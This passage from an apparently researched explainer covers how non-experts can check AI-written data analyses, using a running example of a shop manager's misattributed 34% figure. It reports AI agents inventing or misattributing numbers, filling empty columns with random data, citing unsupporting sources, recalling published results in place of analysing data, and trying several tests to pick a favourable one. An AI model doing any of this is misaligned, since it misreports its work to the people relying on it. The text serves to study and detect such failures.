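| Own understanding of the steps | +0.97 (1.40) | +1.90 (0.99) | +1.77 (1.79) |

People who saw only the text rated the false statements half a point higher than the true ones. With code, people rated the true statements 2.4 points higher than the false ones. With provenance links, that gap was almost 5 points, far larger than with any other signal discussed here.

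Two of the false statements were also misattributed findings, like the 34%. In one, the AI reported that email brought in 45% of visits by people aged 45 to 70, but the calculation covered people of all ages. In the other two false statements, the AI misstated a correct result, for example by reporting a ratio of 1,844 as "over 2,000".

But for the group with provenance links, the researchers had marked both the false number and the conflicting part of the panel in red. This imitates a product in which a second AI checks the findings and colours the ones that fail before the reader sees them. No group saw only the provenance or only the red marks. The −2.17 therefore doesn't show that readers would find errors from provenance alone, and a red mark with no panel might have worked nearly as well. The first experiment had no red marks, but it also had no false statements to find.

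The result for code is less dramatic but easier to interpret, because nothing in the code marked the errors. Belief in false statements still fell by 1.6 points, and belief in true ones rose by 1.3. More than half of the 30 people in that group had little or no coding experience. They may have relied on the printed output, where they could see 1,844 next to a sentence about 2,000. One participant in the group thought the insights seemed accurate because "the facts mostly matched the code outputs". A missing age filter is harder to notice, and the published average combines all four errors, so it doesn't show whether people noticed the missing filter.

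Other features of the experiments made checking easier than it would be at work. The participants had jobs that involved data analysis, and the panel was already open, so nobody had to decide to look. In the Theta experiment, most people never opened a source. The experiments measured participants' own ratings of accuracy, and Law and colleagues point out that they did not test whether anyone made a better decision. Law and one co-author work for the company Adaptive Machines, and the team was testing its own design, so an independent replication would be valuable.

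Most of these results fit Fok and Weld's argument. Belief in false claims fell when people had search results, source links or code to compare a claim with, but not when they had uncertainty displays or explanations of Theta's answers, which gave them little to compare it with. But the Python users show that people can miss an error even when they have everything they need to verify the answer. Source links also barely meet Fok and Weld's standard that a person and an AI together should do better than either alone. People with links were right 52.6% of the time, compared with 50% for Theta alone and less than 50% for people without AI in the pilot.

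### When the signal itself is wrong

The sources in the experiment by Kim and colleagues were all real and relevant. The researchers cite earlier work that found that AI search tools often attach sources that don't support the statement, and that ChatGPT invented some sources. They didn't test how people respond to such sources, but their results give reason for concern. When Theta was wrong, source links raised people's confidence in their own final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale and made the wrong answers seem better justified. Twenty-nine participants wrote that they had rejected answers because there were no sources.

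In about three-quarters of the cases with links, nobody opened one. An invented link would have looked the same to those readers as a real one. The manager's report could also cite "customer comments, rows 1 to 2,000" after the 34% figure even if the system had never opened the file.

Irons and colleagues came closest to directly testing a bad signal. They instructed the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead. Participants, who believed that a different AI was checking the answers, trusted these explanations as much as other participants trusted the article itself. Trust averaged 5.7 out of 7 in both groups.

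Search results can also mislead. Nahar, Lee and colleagues cite research in which people who found inaccurate results made worse decisions than they might have made without searching.

A system that marks errors in red will miss some, and readers may then trust those more because they are unmarked. The figures from Law and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose the system marks a share s of the false statements, and readers believe the ones it misses as much as they believe true ones. Then

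average rating of false statements = s × (−2.17) + (1 − s) × 2.79

This falls below the text-only rating of +1.63 once the system marks more than about 23% of the errors, and below the rating with code once it marks more than about 56%. So even a mediocre checker might help on average. But each error it missed would be more convincing, rated up to +2.79 instead of +1.63. The assumption is pessimistic, because a careful reader might notice the missing filter in the panel even without a red mark.

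Provenance links can also point to the wrong calculation, because in this design the model chooses which cell to cite. If it cited the count for all 2,000 comments, the panel would show a real calculation, and the manager would have to notice that no step picked out cancellations. Invented data would be harder to catch. If an agent had filled an empty column with random numbers, as some of the Earth-science agents did, the panel would show a correct average of those numbers.

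A panel showing recorded steps is harder to fake than an explanation, a citation or a confidence score, because the software records a result only when a calculation has run.

### How the signals compare

The table ranks the signals by the strength of the evidence that they pass the test. The last two failed the test in reasonable experiments. Explanations rank last, even though chat assistants usually give them by default.

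| Signal | Belief in false items | Belief in true items | Evidence and main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Web search results | Lower | Unchanged, or higher after people's own search | 560 people in Nahar, Lee and colleagues; the results nearly always contained a correct answer |
| 2. Source links | Lower | Unchanged or slightly higher | 308 people in Kim and colleagues; all sources were genuine, and most people opened none |
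| 3. General warning | Slightly lower | Unchanged | 419 people in Nahar, Seo and colleagues; small effect in a single short session |
| 4. Visible code with its output | Much lower | Higher | 60 people in the two groups compared by Law and colleagues; self-rated, and all had data-related jobs |
| 5. Provenance links with errors marked in red | Very much lower | Higher | 60 people in the same experiment; the links can't be separated from the marks |
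| 6. Visible contradictions | Lower | Not tested | Three questions in Kim and colleagues, not assigned at random |
| 7. Selected paragraphs instead of the full source | Similar or slightly lower | Slightly lower | 108 people in Irons and colleagues; no group without a source |
| 8. Editable steps | No clear change | Not tested | 18 Python users in Kazemitabaar and colleagues |
| 9. Provenance links without error marks | Not tested | Higher | 60 people in the first experiment by Law and colleagues, which had no false statements |
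| 10. Uncertainty highlighting | Unchanged or higher | Unchanged or higher | 192 people in Villavicencio and colleagues; no gain in accuracy |
| 11. AI explanations | Higher | Higher | 308 people in Kim and colleagues and 108 in Irons and colleagues, with similar results |

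## Which checking procedures work for people without expertise

If the manager's AI system offers none of the better signals, the manager needs a check that would give a different result if the 34% were wrong. Finding one isn't easy for people without training. *It's like a rubber duck that talks back* (Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues, 2024) lists verifying the results among the main difficulties for 15 people who used Microsoft's Bing Chat to analyse data.

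### How analysts check an AI's work

Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, watched 22 employees of a large software company check analyses by ChatGPT's code tool. Participants could see the AI's explanation, its code, the original data and the table each step produced. All had experience analysing data, but more than half were at most somewhat comfortable with programming, and one had never written code.

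Across 52 checks, the analysts followed the procedure to find out what the AI had done and examined the data to find out whether the result made sense. They started with the procedure in 41 checks and often turned to the data once something looked wrong. One task asked for the five best-rated Nivea products, and the AI had overlooked a brand called "Nivea Men". An analyst who suspected this confirmed it by filtering the original table. Virk and Liu's business staff, who had only a description to read, seldom noticed such omissions.

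Following the steps of an analysis takes the most training. Participants who couldn't fully read the Python code were less sure of their verdicts, though some could follow it because they recognised the operations from another data language. Even someone who isn't reading code has to understand what filtering, grouping and merging do to a table.

Other checks mainly require knowledge of the subject. One participant noticed that *Jurassic World* is not a Bollywood film, and another thought that 2,800 flights sounded like a lot. Anyone who can sort and filter a spreadsheet can look up a few results in the original data.

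Simple checks can also make a wrong result look right. A finance manager wanted to see whether a table's percentages added up to 100 across languages. Gu and colleagues report that they did, but that they should have added up to 100 across genres instead. Another participant worked out an expected answer partly from the AI's explanation, and so accepted a wrong result that matched it. Gu and colleagues did not measure how often each procedure caught an error, so their study is better evidence of what analysts do than of what works.

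### Leaving the page

Professional fact-checkers spend very little time on the text they are judging. *Lateral Reading* (Wineburg and McGrew, 2017) compared 10 fact-checkers with 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates. In one task, they judged two websites with articles about bullying, one from the American Academy of Pediatrics and the other from the American College of Pediatricians. The Academy is the largest professional organization of pediatricians, with 64,000 members. The College is a splinter group of a few hundred members that broke away over adoption by same-sex couples, but its site has an official-looking logo and a mild "About Us" page.

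The historians and students mostly stayed on the site and judged it by what they found there. The fact-checkers left almost at once and searched for what others had written about the organisation, a method Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. One left the College's page after eight seconds. The table shows the average quality of each group's conclusions, on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Group | Conclusion about the College | Conclusion about the Academy |
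|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Historians | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Students | 0.16 | 0.4 |

Most of the students thought the College was the more reliable of the two. The historians evaluate documents for a living, so general skill in critical reading was evidently not enough.

People can learn lateral reading. In a study across an urban school district, *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, students who practised it in class got better at judging the credibility of online material. *Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) pooled 64 controlled studies of teaching people to evaluate sources. The average gain was 0.42 standard deviations, and lateral reading had the largest effects. But results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a small loss (−0.33) to a large gain (1.17).

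People use lateral reading to judge whether a source is trustworthy, but the manager needs to check a single number. The manager can still borrow the habit of leaving the report early, in this case to look at the file of comments or the trace.

### Tracing a number to its source

Once in the trace, the obvious thing to do is search for the number. Alfaqeeh and colleagues show why that fails. They labelled 256 numbers by hand in 18 of the papers that agents had submitted to *Into the Unknown*. After they set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors, 211 numbers remained:

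| Label | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Traceable to the result the paper describes | 158 |
| In the agent's files, but belonging to something else | 47 |
| Not in the files | 6 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were misattributed, or 81% after adjusting for how the researchers drew the sample. Some papers reported a standard deviation as an average, or one run's result as the average of several. One reported a multiplier of 1.57 that matched only a line recording how many seconds a step had taken. The other six numbers were missing but not necessarily invented, because an agent may have computed a value without saving it or quoted it from another paper.

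Searching for a number anywhere in the files failed to catch between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers, depending on the sample, because the files contain so many numbers that nearly any value will turn up. When the researchers changed the last digits of reported numbers to make them wrong, 87% of the altered values still matched a number in the files.

Their own checker, a program that uses no AI model, also compares the words around the number. It takes the words near the number in the paper (C) and the words that label a matching entry in the files (E), and computes

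score = (words in both C and E) ÷ √[(different words in C and E together) × (words in C)]

One paper reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits. The files contained 0.87487 under the label half_chain_entropy_bits, which gave a score of 0.38, above the required 0.12. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries. The best match was a training setting, which scored only 0.11.

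The checker then repeats the search with up to ten decoys, which are slightly different numbers placed in the same sentence. For 0.4583, they run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. If a decoy scores as well as the original number, the match could be a coincidence, so the checker certifies a number only if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's. Most of the protection against misattribution comes from comparing words. The decoys guard against invented numbers, and they cut the share of deliberately wrong values that the checker certified from 18.9% to 1.3%.

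The checker certified 85 of the 211 numbers, and 78 of those were traceable. These figures may slightly overstate its accuracy, because when one of the researchers relabelled 20 numbers without seeing the earlier labels, five changed, all to "belonging to something else".

However, the checker certified only about 23% of numbers, after the same adjustment for sampling. Of the 126 it didn't certify, 80 were traceable, so a reader who took "not verified" to mean "false" would wrongly reject those 80 to catch the other 46. The checker often failed to certify traceable numbers because a sentence contained several at once or a log entry had a vague label. In the papers set aside for the final test, about 69% of all numbers were traceable. The share was about 95% among certified numbers and still 57% among uncertified ones.

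The checker might also certify the manager's misattributed figure. Suppose the program that counted all 2,000 comments saved its result as late_delivery_share. The sentence "34% of cancellations mention late delivery" has four main words, and two of them are in that label, which gives a score of 0.45. The 34% would pass unless the files held similar entries for nearby percentages. Alfaqeeh and colleagues point out that a certificate shows only that a recorded result supports the number, not that the analysis behind it was sound. Somebody would also have to adapt their software to the manager's files.

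### Checks a layperson can do or order

The next table lists checks that don't require reading code. The costs are rough guesses for the file of customer comments.

| Check | Good at catching | Tends to miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recount a random sample | Wrong counts and shares, whatever went wrong | Errors of a few points; wrong causes | 25 minutes for 100 comments |
| Ask for the rows behind the number | Counts with no rows, or rows from the wrong group | Rows that the system overlooked | 10 minutes |
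| Repeat in a fresh session | One-off mistakes and unstable conclusions | Mistakes that every run makes | A few minutes and a usage fee per run |
| Run it on shuffled data | Findings that don't depend on the data | Errors that shuffling doesn't affect | 15 minutes |
| Ask a question with a known answer | Failed uploads and skipped steps | Errors that occur only in the main analysis | 5 to 15 minutes |
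| Estimate before reading | Absurd values | Plausible wrong values | 2 minutes |
| Have a second AI read the trace | Steps that never ran | Many misattributed numbers | A few minutes, plus false alarms |
| Have an analyst read the trace | Skipped steps and poor methods | Whatever the analyst doesn't think to look for | An hour or more |

### Recounting a random sample

If the file has a column that marks cancellations, the manager can filter for them, add a column of random numbers, sort by it and read the first 100 comments. The manager should decide beforehand whether "my parcel never came" counts as late delivery.

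A sample won't match the full count exactly. The usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) ÷ n] × √[(N − n) ÷ (N − 1)]

where p is the reported share, n the number of comments read and N the number in the group. With p = 0.34, n = 100 and N = 500, the margin is 8.3 percentage points. If the 34% is right, the manager should therefore find between 26 and 42 mentions in 100 comments about 95% of the time. Anything outside that range is a reason to doubt the figure. The next table shows how often this rule would expose the 34% if the true share were 19%.

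| Comments read | Margin of error | Chance of exposing the 34% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±16 points | 48% |
| 50 | ±12 points | 66% |
| 100 | ±8 points | 96% |
| 200 | ±5 points | over 99% |

The recount of 100 is about 27 times as likely to pass the 34% figure if it is correct as if the true share is 19%. If those were the only two possibilities and the manager began 80% sure that the figure was correct, a pass would justify about 99% confidence. Smaller errors are harder to catch. If the true share were 29%, the same recount would expose the mistake only about one time in five.

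A recount also gives the manager an estimate to replace a bad number. If 18 of the 100 comments mention late delivery, the true share is probably between 11% and 25%. But the recount tests whether the claim is true, not whether the system did the analysis, so a correct guess of 34% would usually pass. That may not matter for a decision about couriers, but it means that passing the recount is little reason to trust the rest of the report.

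To judge the whole report, the manager can pick findings at random and check each one. If all 20 findings in a sample are supported, up to 14% of the report's findings could still be unsupported, at 95% confidence. Random selection matters because the headline numbers may be the most reliable. The AI judge for *Into the Unknown* rated Claude-Opus-5.5 almost as highly for integrity as GPT-5.6-Sol, but examined only a few main numbers in each paper. The checker that Alfaqeeh and colleagues built certified 63% of Sol's numbers and only 14% of Opus-5.5's. They hypothesize that Opus-5.5 reported its main results correctly and was less careful with the others.

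The statistics of sampling have long been settled, but no controlled test seems to have measured how well laypeople carry out such a recount on an AI system's report.

### Asking for the rows

A quicker check than reading 100 comments is to ask the system for the row numbers of the 170 cancellations that mention late delivery, then look up a few in the original file instead of relying on the system's quotations.

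This works especially well for catching the misattributed 34%, which came from 680 comments, only 95 of them from customers who cancelled. If the manager looked up three of the 680 at random, the chance that all three came from customers who cancelled would be less than 1 in 300. The system might instead respond to the request by doing the count properly for the first time, in which case the manager would get 95 rows where the report implies 170.

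To check for comments that the system left out, the manager can read a random 30 of the 330 cancellations that aren't on the list. If 20 of the 330 mention late delivery in different words, the sample will include at least one of them about 86% of the time.

Analysts in the study by Gu and colleagues looked up results in the original data in much this way, and provenance links automate part of the lookup. As with recounts, there seems to be no experiment on how many errors untrained people catch by asking for rows. The method works best for counts, because an average depends on every row and no specific rows correspond to a claim that late parcels *cause* cancellations.

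### Repeating the analysis

The manager can also start a new session, upload the file again and ask the same question. A made-up figure may change, while one counted by a program should stay the same if the rules for counting are clear.

Disagreement is normal on harder questions, so two different answers are not a sign that either analysis was fabricated. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had AI agents carry out 4,946 independent analyses of three datasets. Each agent received a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, and chose everything else itself. Agents with the same data often reached opposite conclusions, even after an AI auditor had removed the invalid analyses. Similarly, when 29 human teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, 20 found significant evidence that they do and nine did not.

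The wording of the question also affects the answer. Bertran and colleagues told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and pushed others to find support for it. The share of agents that concluded that the hypothesis was supported differed between these extremes by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. A manager who repeats the question should therefore ask it neutrally, without mentioning the 34%.

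Agreement between runs can also mislead. In pilot runs, some agents recalled the published result of the football study instead of analysing the data, and those runs would agree perfectly. A month missing from a stored file would also affect every session that used the file. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) reports that one agent's individual estimates varied with small details such as random seeds, but its overall conclusions followed closely from a few analytic choices. Two summaries may therefore agree because the agent made the same choices in both runs.

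The number of runs needed depends on the question. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) ran OpenAI's Codex repeatedly on 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question. For most datasets, about five runs gave the same verdict as 100, but three borderline ones needed far more. A single run could produce a "yes" on any of the 11, although the evidence supported a "yes" for only five.

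Repeating an analysis many times takes a lot of computing. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes a pilot in which 150 agents tested six hypotheses on stock-market data in three stages. It then proposes listing the main analytic choices once, which takes eight agent sessions per paper instead of 450 runs per dataset.

### Shuffled data and known answers

Repeating an analysis can't expose a system that gives the same wrong answer every time. Rewolinski and colleagues therefore also ran Codex on data in which they had shuffled each column separately. This keeps the same values in each column but breaks any connection between the columns. If a "yes" on the original data was based on such a connection, Codex should no longer answer "yes" on the shuffled data.

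Codex answered each question on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes), 100 times with the real data and 100 times with shuffled data. The runs included small changes that shouldn't matter, such as renamed columns or a user who expressed an opinion. Rewolinski and colleagues then measured how far the two sets of answers overlapped:

overlap = ∫ min[f_real(x), f_shuffled(x)] dx

Here f is the distribution of answers over the scale. An overlap of 0 means the answers to real and shuffled data never coincide, and 1 means they look the same. The researchers treated any overlap above 0.2 as a failure.

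The shuffled data made a difference in one case, a dataset about Californian schools. Codex's answers averaged 55.8 on that dataset and 53.5 on one about mortgages, so both looked like a weak "yes". But the overlap with its answers on shuffled data was 0.28 for schools and 0.10 for mortgages, which means that Codex often gave similar answers about the schools when there was nothing to find. In the five other datasets without a well-supported "yes", Codex leaned towards "no" on average, which repetition alone would have shown.

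When Codex did find a strong relationship in shuffled data, it had either misread what statistical significance means or tried several tests and relied on the most favourable one. Asking an AI how sure it is can't replace the check. A second agent reviewed each analysis and predicted how often a rerun would give a more positive answer. Its predictions correlated with the actual results at 0.34 on the real data and only 0.18 on shuffled data.

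The manager could try a small version in a spreadsheet by copying the file, shuffling only the column that marks cancellations, and asking the system for the count again. A system that uses the column to pick out cancellations will now get 500 random comments, so the count should change. If the first answer was 170 of 500 and the second is exactly the same, the system may well have ignored the column or written the number without counting. Even if the true share in all comments were 34%, a correct count would be exactly 170 only about 4% of the time. A count is a better test than a rounded percentage, which would match by chance much more often.

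Asking a question with a known answer is easier still. The manager probably knows from the shop's records that the file has 2,000 comments and 500 cancellations, and a system that received an empty or shortened file should have trouble reproducing both numbers. Adding invented comments to the file is a stronger check. Suppose no real customer mentions purple boxes, and the manager adds 40 cancellations complaining about them to a copy. The correct share of cancellations that mention purple boxes is then 40 of 540, or 7.4%. A system that doesn't separate cancellations from other comments will report 40 of 2,040, or 2.0%.

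Both checks test what the system does when the manager tries them, which may not be what it did when it wrote the report, so it's better to include the invented comments in the original request and remove them from the results afterwards. Rewolinski and colleagues provide evidence for shuffling when it is automated and run many times, but there seems to be no controlled test of laypeople using either check.

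### Estimating before reading

The easiest check is to write down a rough guess before opening the report. The manager then doesn't start from the report's number, and in the medical research described earlier, people deferred less to an AI when they formed their own view first. One analyst in a study by Gu and colleagues estimated how many rows a merged table should have and noticed that the AI's table had a different number.

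An estimate's usefulness as a check depends on how much the reader knows. A manager who expects "somewhere between 10% and 40%" would accept either 19% or 34%. An analyst whose expectation comes partly from the AI's explanation would do better to make the estimate before reading it. If a result doesn't match the estimate, the manager should recount before rejecting it, because a surprising result may still be correct. No controlled test seems to have settled whether this habit helps people catch unsupported findings in AI reports.

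### A second checker

The manager can give another AI both the report and the trace, and ask whether the trace supports the report. The report alone is not enough. In Jiang, Feng and colleagues' *BadScientist* (2025), AI reviewers that saw only the papers recommended accepting up to 82% of those with invented experiments, and were barely better than chance at detecting them. The audit by Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah also worked much better with logs and code than without them.

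AI checkers accept too many misattributed numbers, even when they have the right evidence. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same passages and file entries that their human labellers had seen. It accepted 95% of the traceable numbers, far more than the researchers' own checker did, but also 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. On numbers not used for tuning, the two methods together did better than either alone, and 51 of the 52 numbers that both accepted were traceable. The researchers recommend using the AI to sort the uncertified numbers for a person to review.

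Language models seem better at checking some things than at producing them. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found that models learn to recognise a correct fact before they can state it. But after learning an updated fact, the models often accepted both the old answer and the new one. A model also could not have learned the share of one shop's cancellations in training.

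A second checker helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two checkers catch shares a and b of the errors and their misses are unrelated, then

share caught by at least one = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

If one check catches 70% of errors and a second, independent check catches 60%, the two together would catch 88%. If the second catches only errors that the first also catches, the total stays at 70%. Two AI systems that read the same misleading label are likely to make the same mistake.

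A human analyst may notice a wrong method as well as a wrong number, but costs more, and reviewers in the FARS study who could open the files still seem to have missed problems. A narrow request helps in either case. The manager can ask how many comments were in the table before and after the step that picks out cancellations, and where those counts appear in the log, rather than whether the analysis is correct. The counts should be 2,000 and 500. If both are 2,000, the manager can see that the step removed nothing without reading any code.

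### Inserted test errors

When a checker reports no problems, the manager can't tell whether the checker was careful. Airport security services have the same problem with screeners, and inserting fake weapons into X-ray images helps because the service can count how many each screener misses, and the screener learns of each miss immediately.

The same idea can measure a check of an AI report. A colleague changes some of the numbers in a copy, keeps a list, and passes the copy to the checker. Then

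estimated real errors = real errors found ÷ share of planted errors found

If the checker finds 6 of 10 planted errors and 3 real ones, the report probably contains about 5 real errors, 2 of which the checker missed. This estimate is rough because, with only 10 planted errors, the checker's true success rate could be anywhere from 26% to 88%. That uncertainty alone would put the number of real errors between about 3 and 11.

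The planted errors must also be as hard to find as the real ones. In a small results table, an invented number is easier to catch than a real number from the wrong row, so the colleague should mostly swap real numbers between rows. The restored report must not contain any planted errors. People have long used planted errors in inspection work, but the method seems to be untested on AI-written analyses.

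### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematics has a way to check proofs that hardly depends on how convincing the text is. A person or an AI writes the proof in the formal language of a program such as Lean. A small part of that program, called the kernel, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules. This works even when a language model has written thousands of lines that no human has read. A false theorem cannot pass unless the kernel has a fault or the proof uses an unsound extra assumption.

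People still have to read the theorem and the definitions it uses. If someone leaves out a condition or defines a term wrongly, the kernel may correctly verify a statement that nobody meant to prove. Reading the theorem and definitions is much less work than reading the proof, though it takes some expertise.

The closest equivalent for data is to rerun the saved program on the original file and compare its output with the report. This would catch a number that no program produced. A layperson could do it if the AI system offered a button to rerun the program. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also suggest having agents insert numbers directly from their results files instead of retyping them, which they think would remove most of the misattribution they saw.

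Neither step would necessarily catch the manager's 34%. A program that counts all 2,000 comments will return 34% every time, and if it saves the result as "cancellations", the report will repeat the wrong label. As with a theorem, somebody has to compare what the program computed with the claim in the report. Here they only need to check whether the calculation used the correct number of comments, 500.
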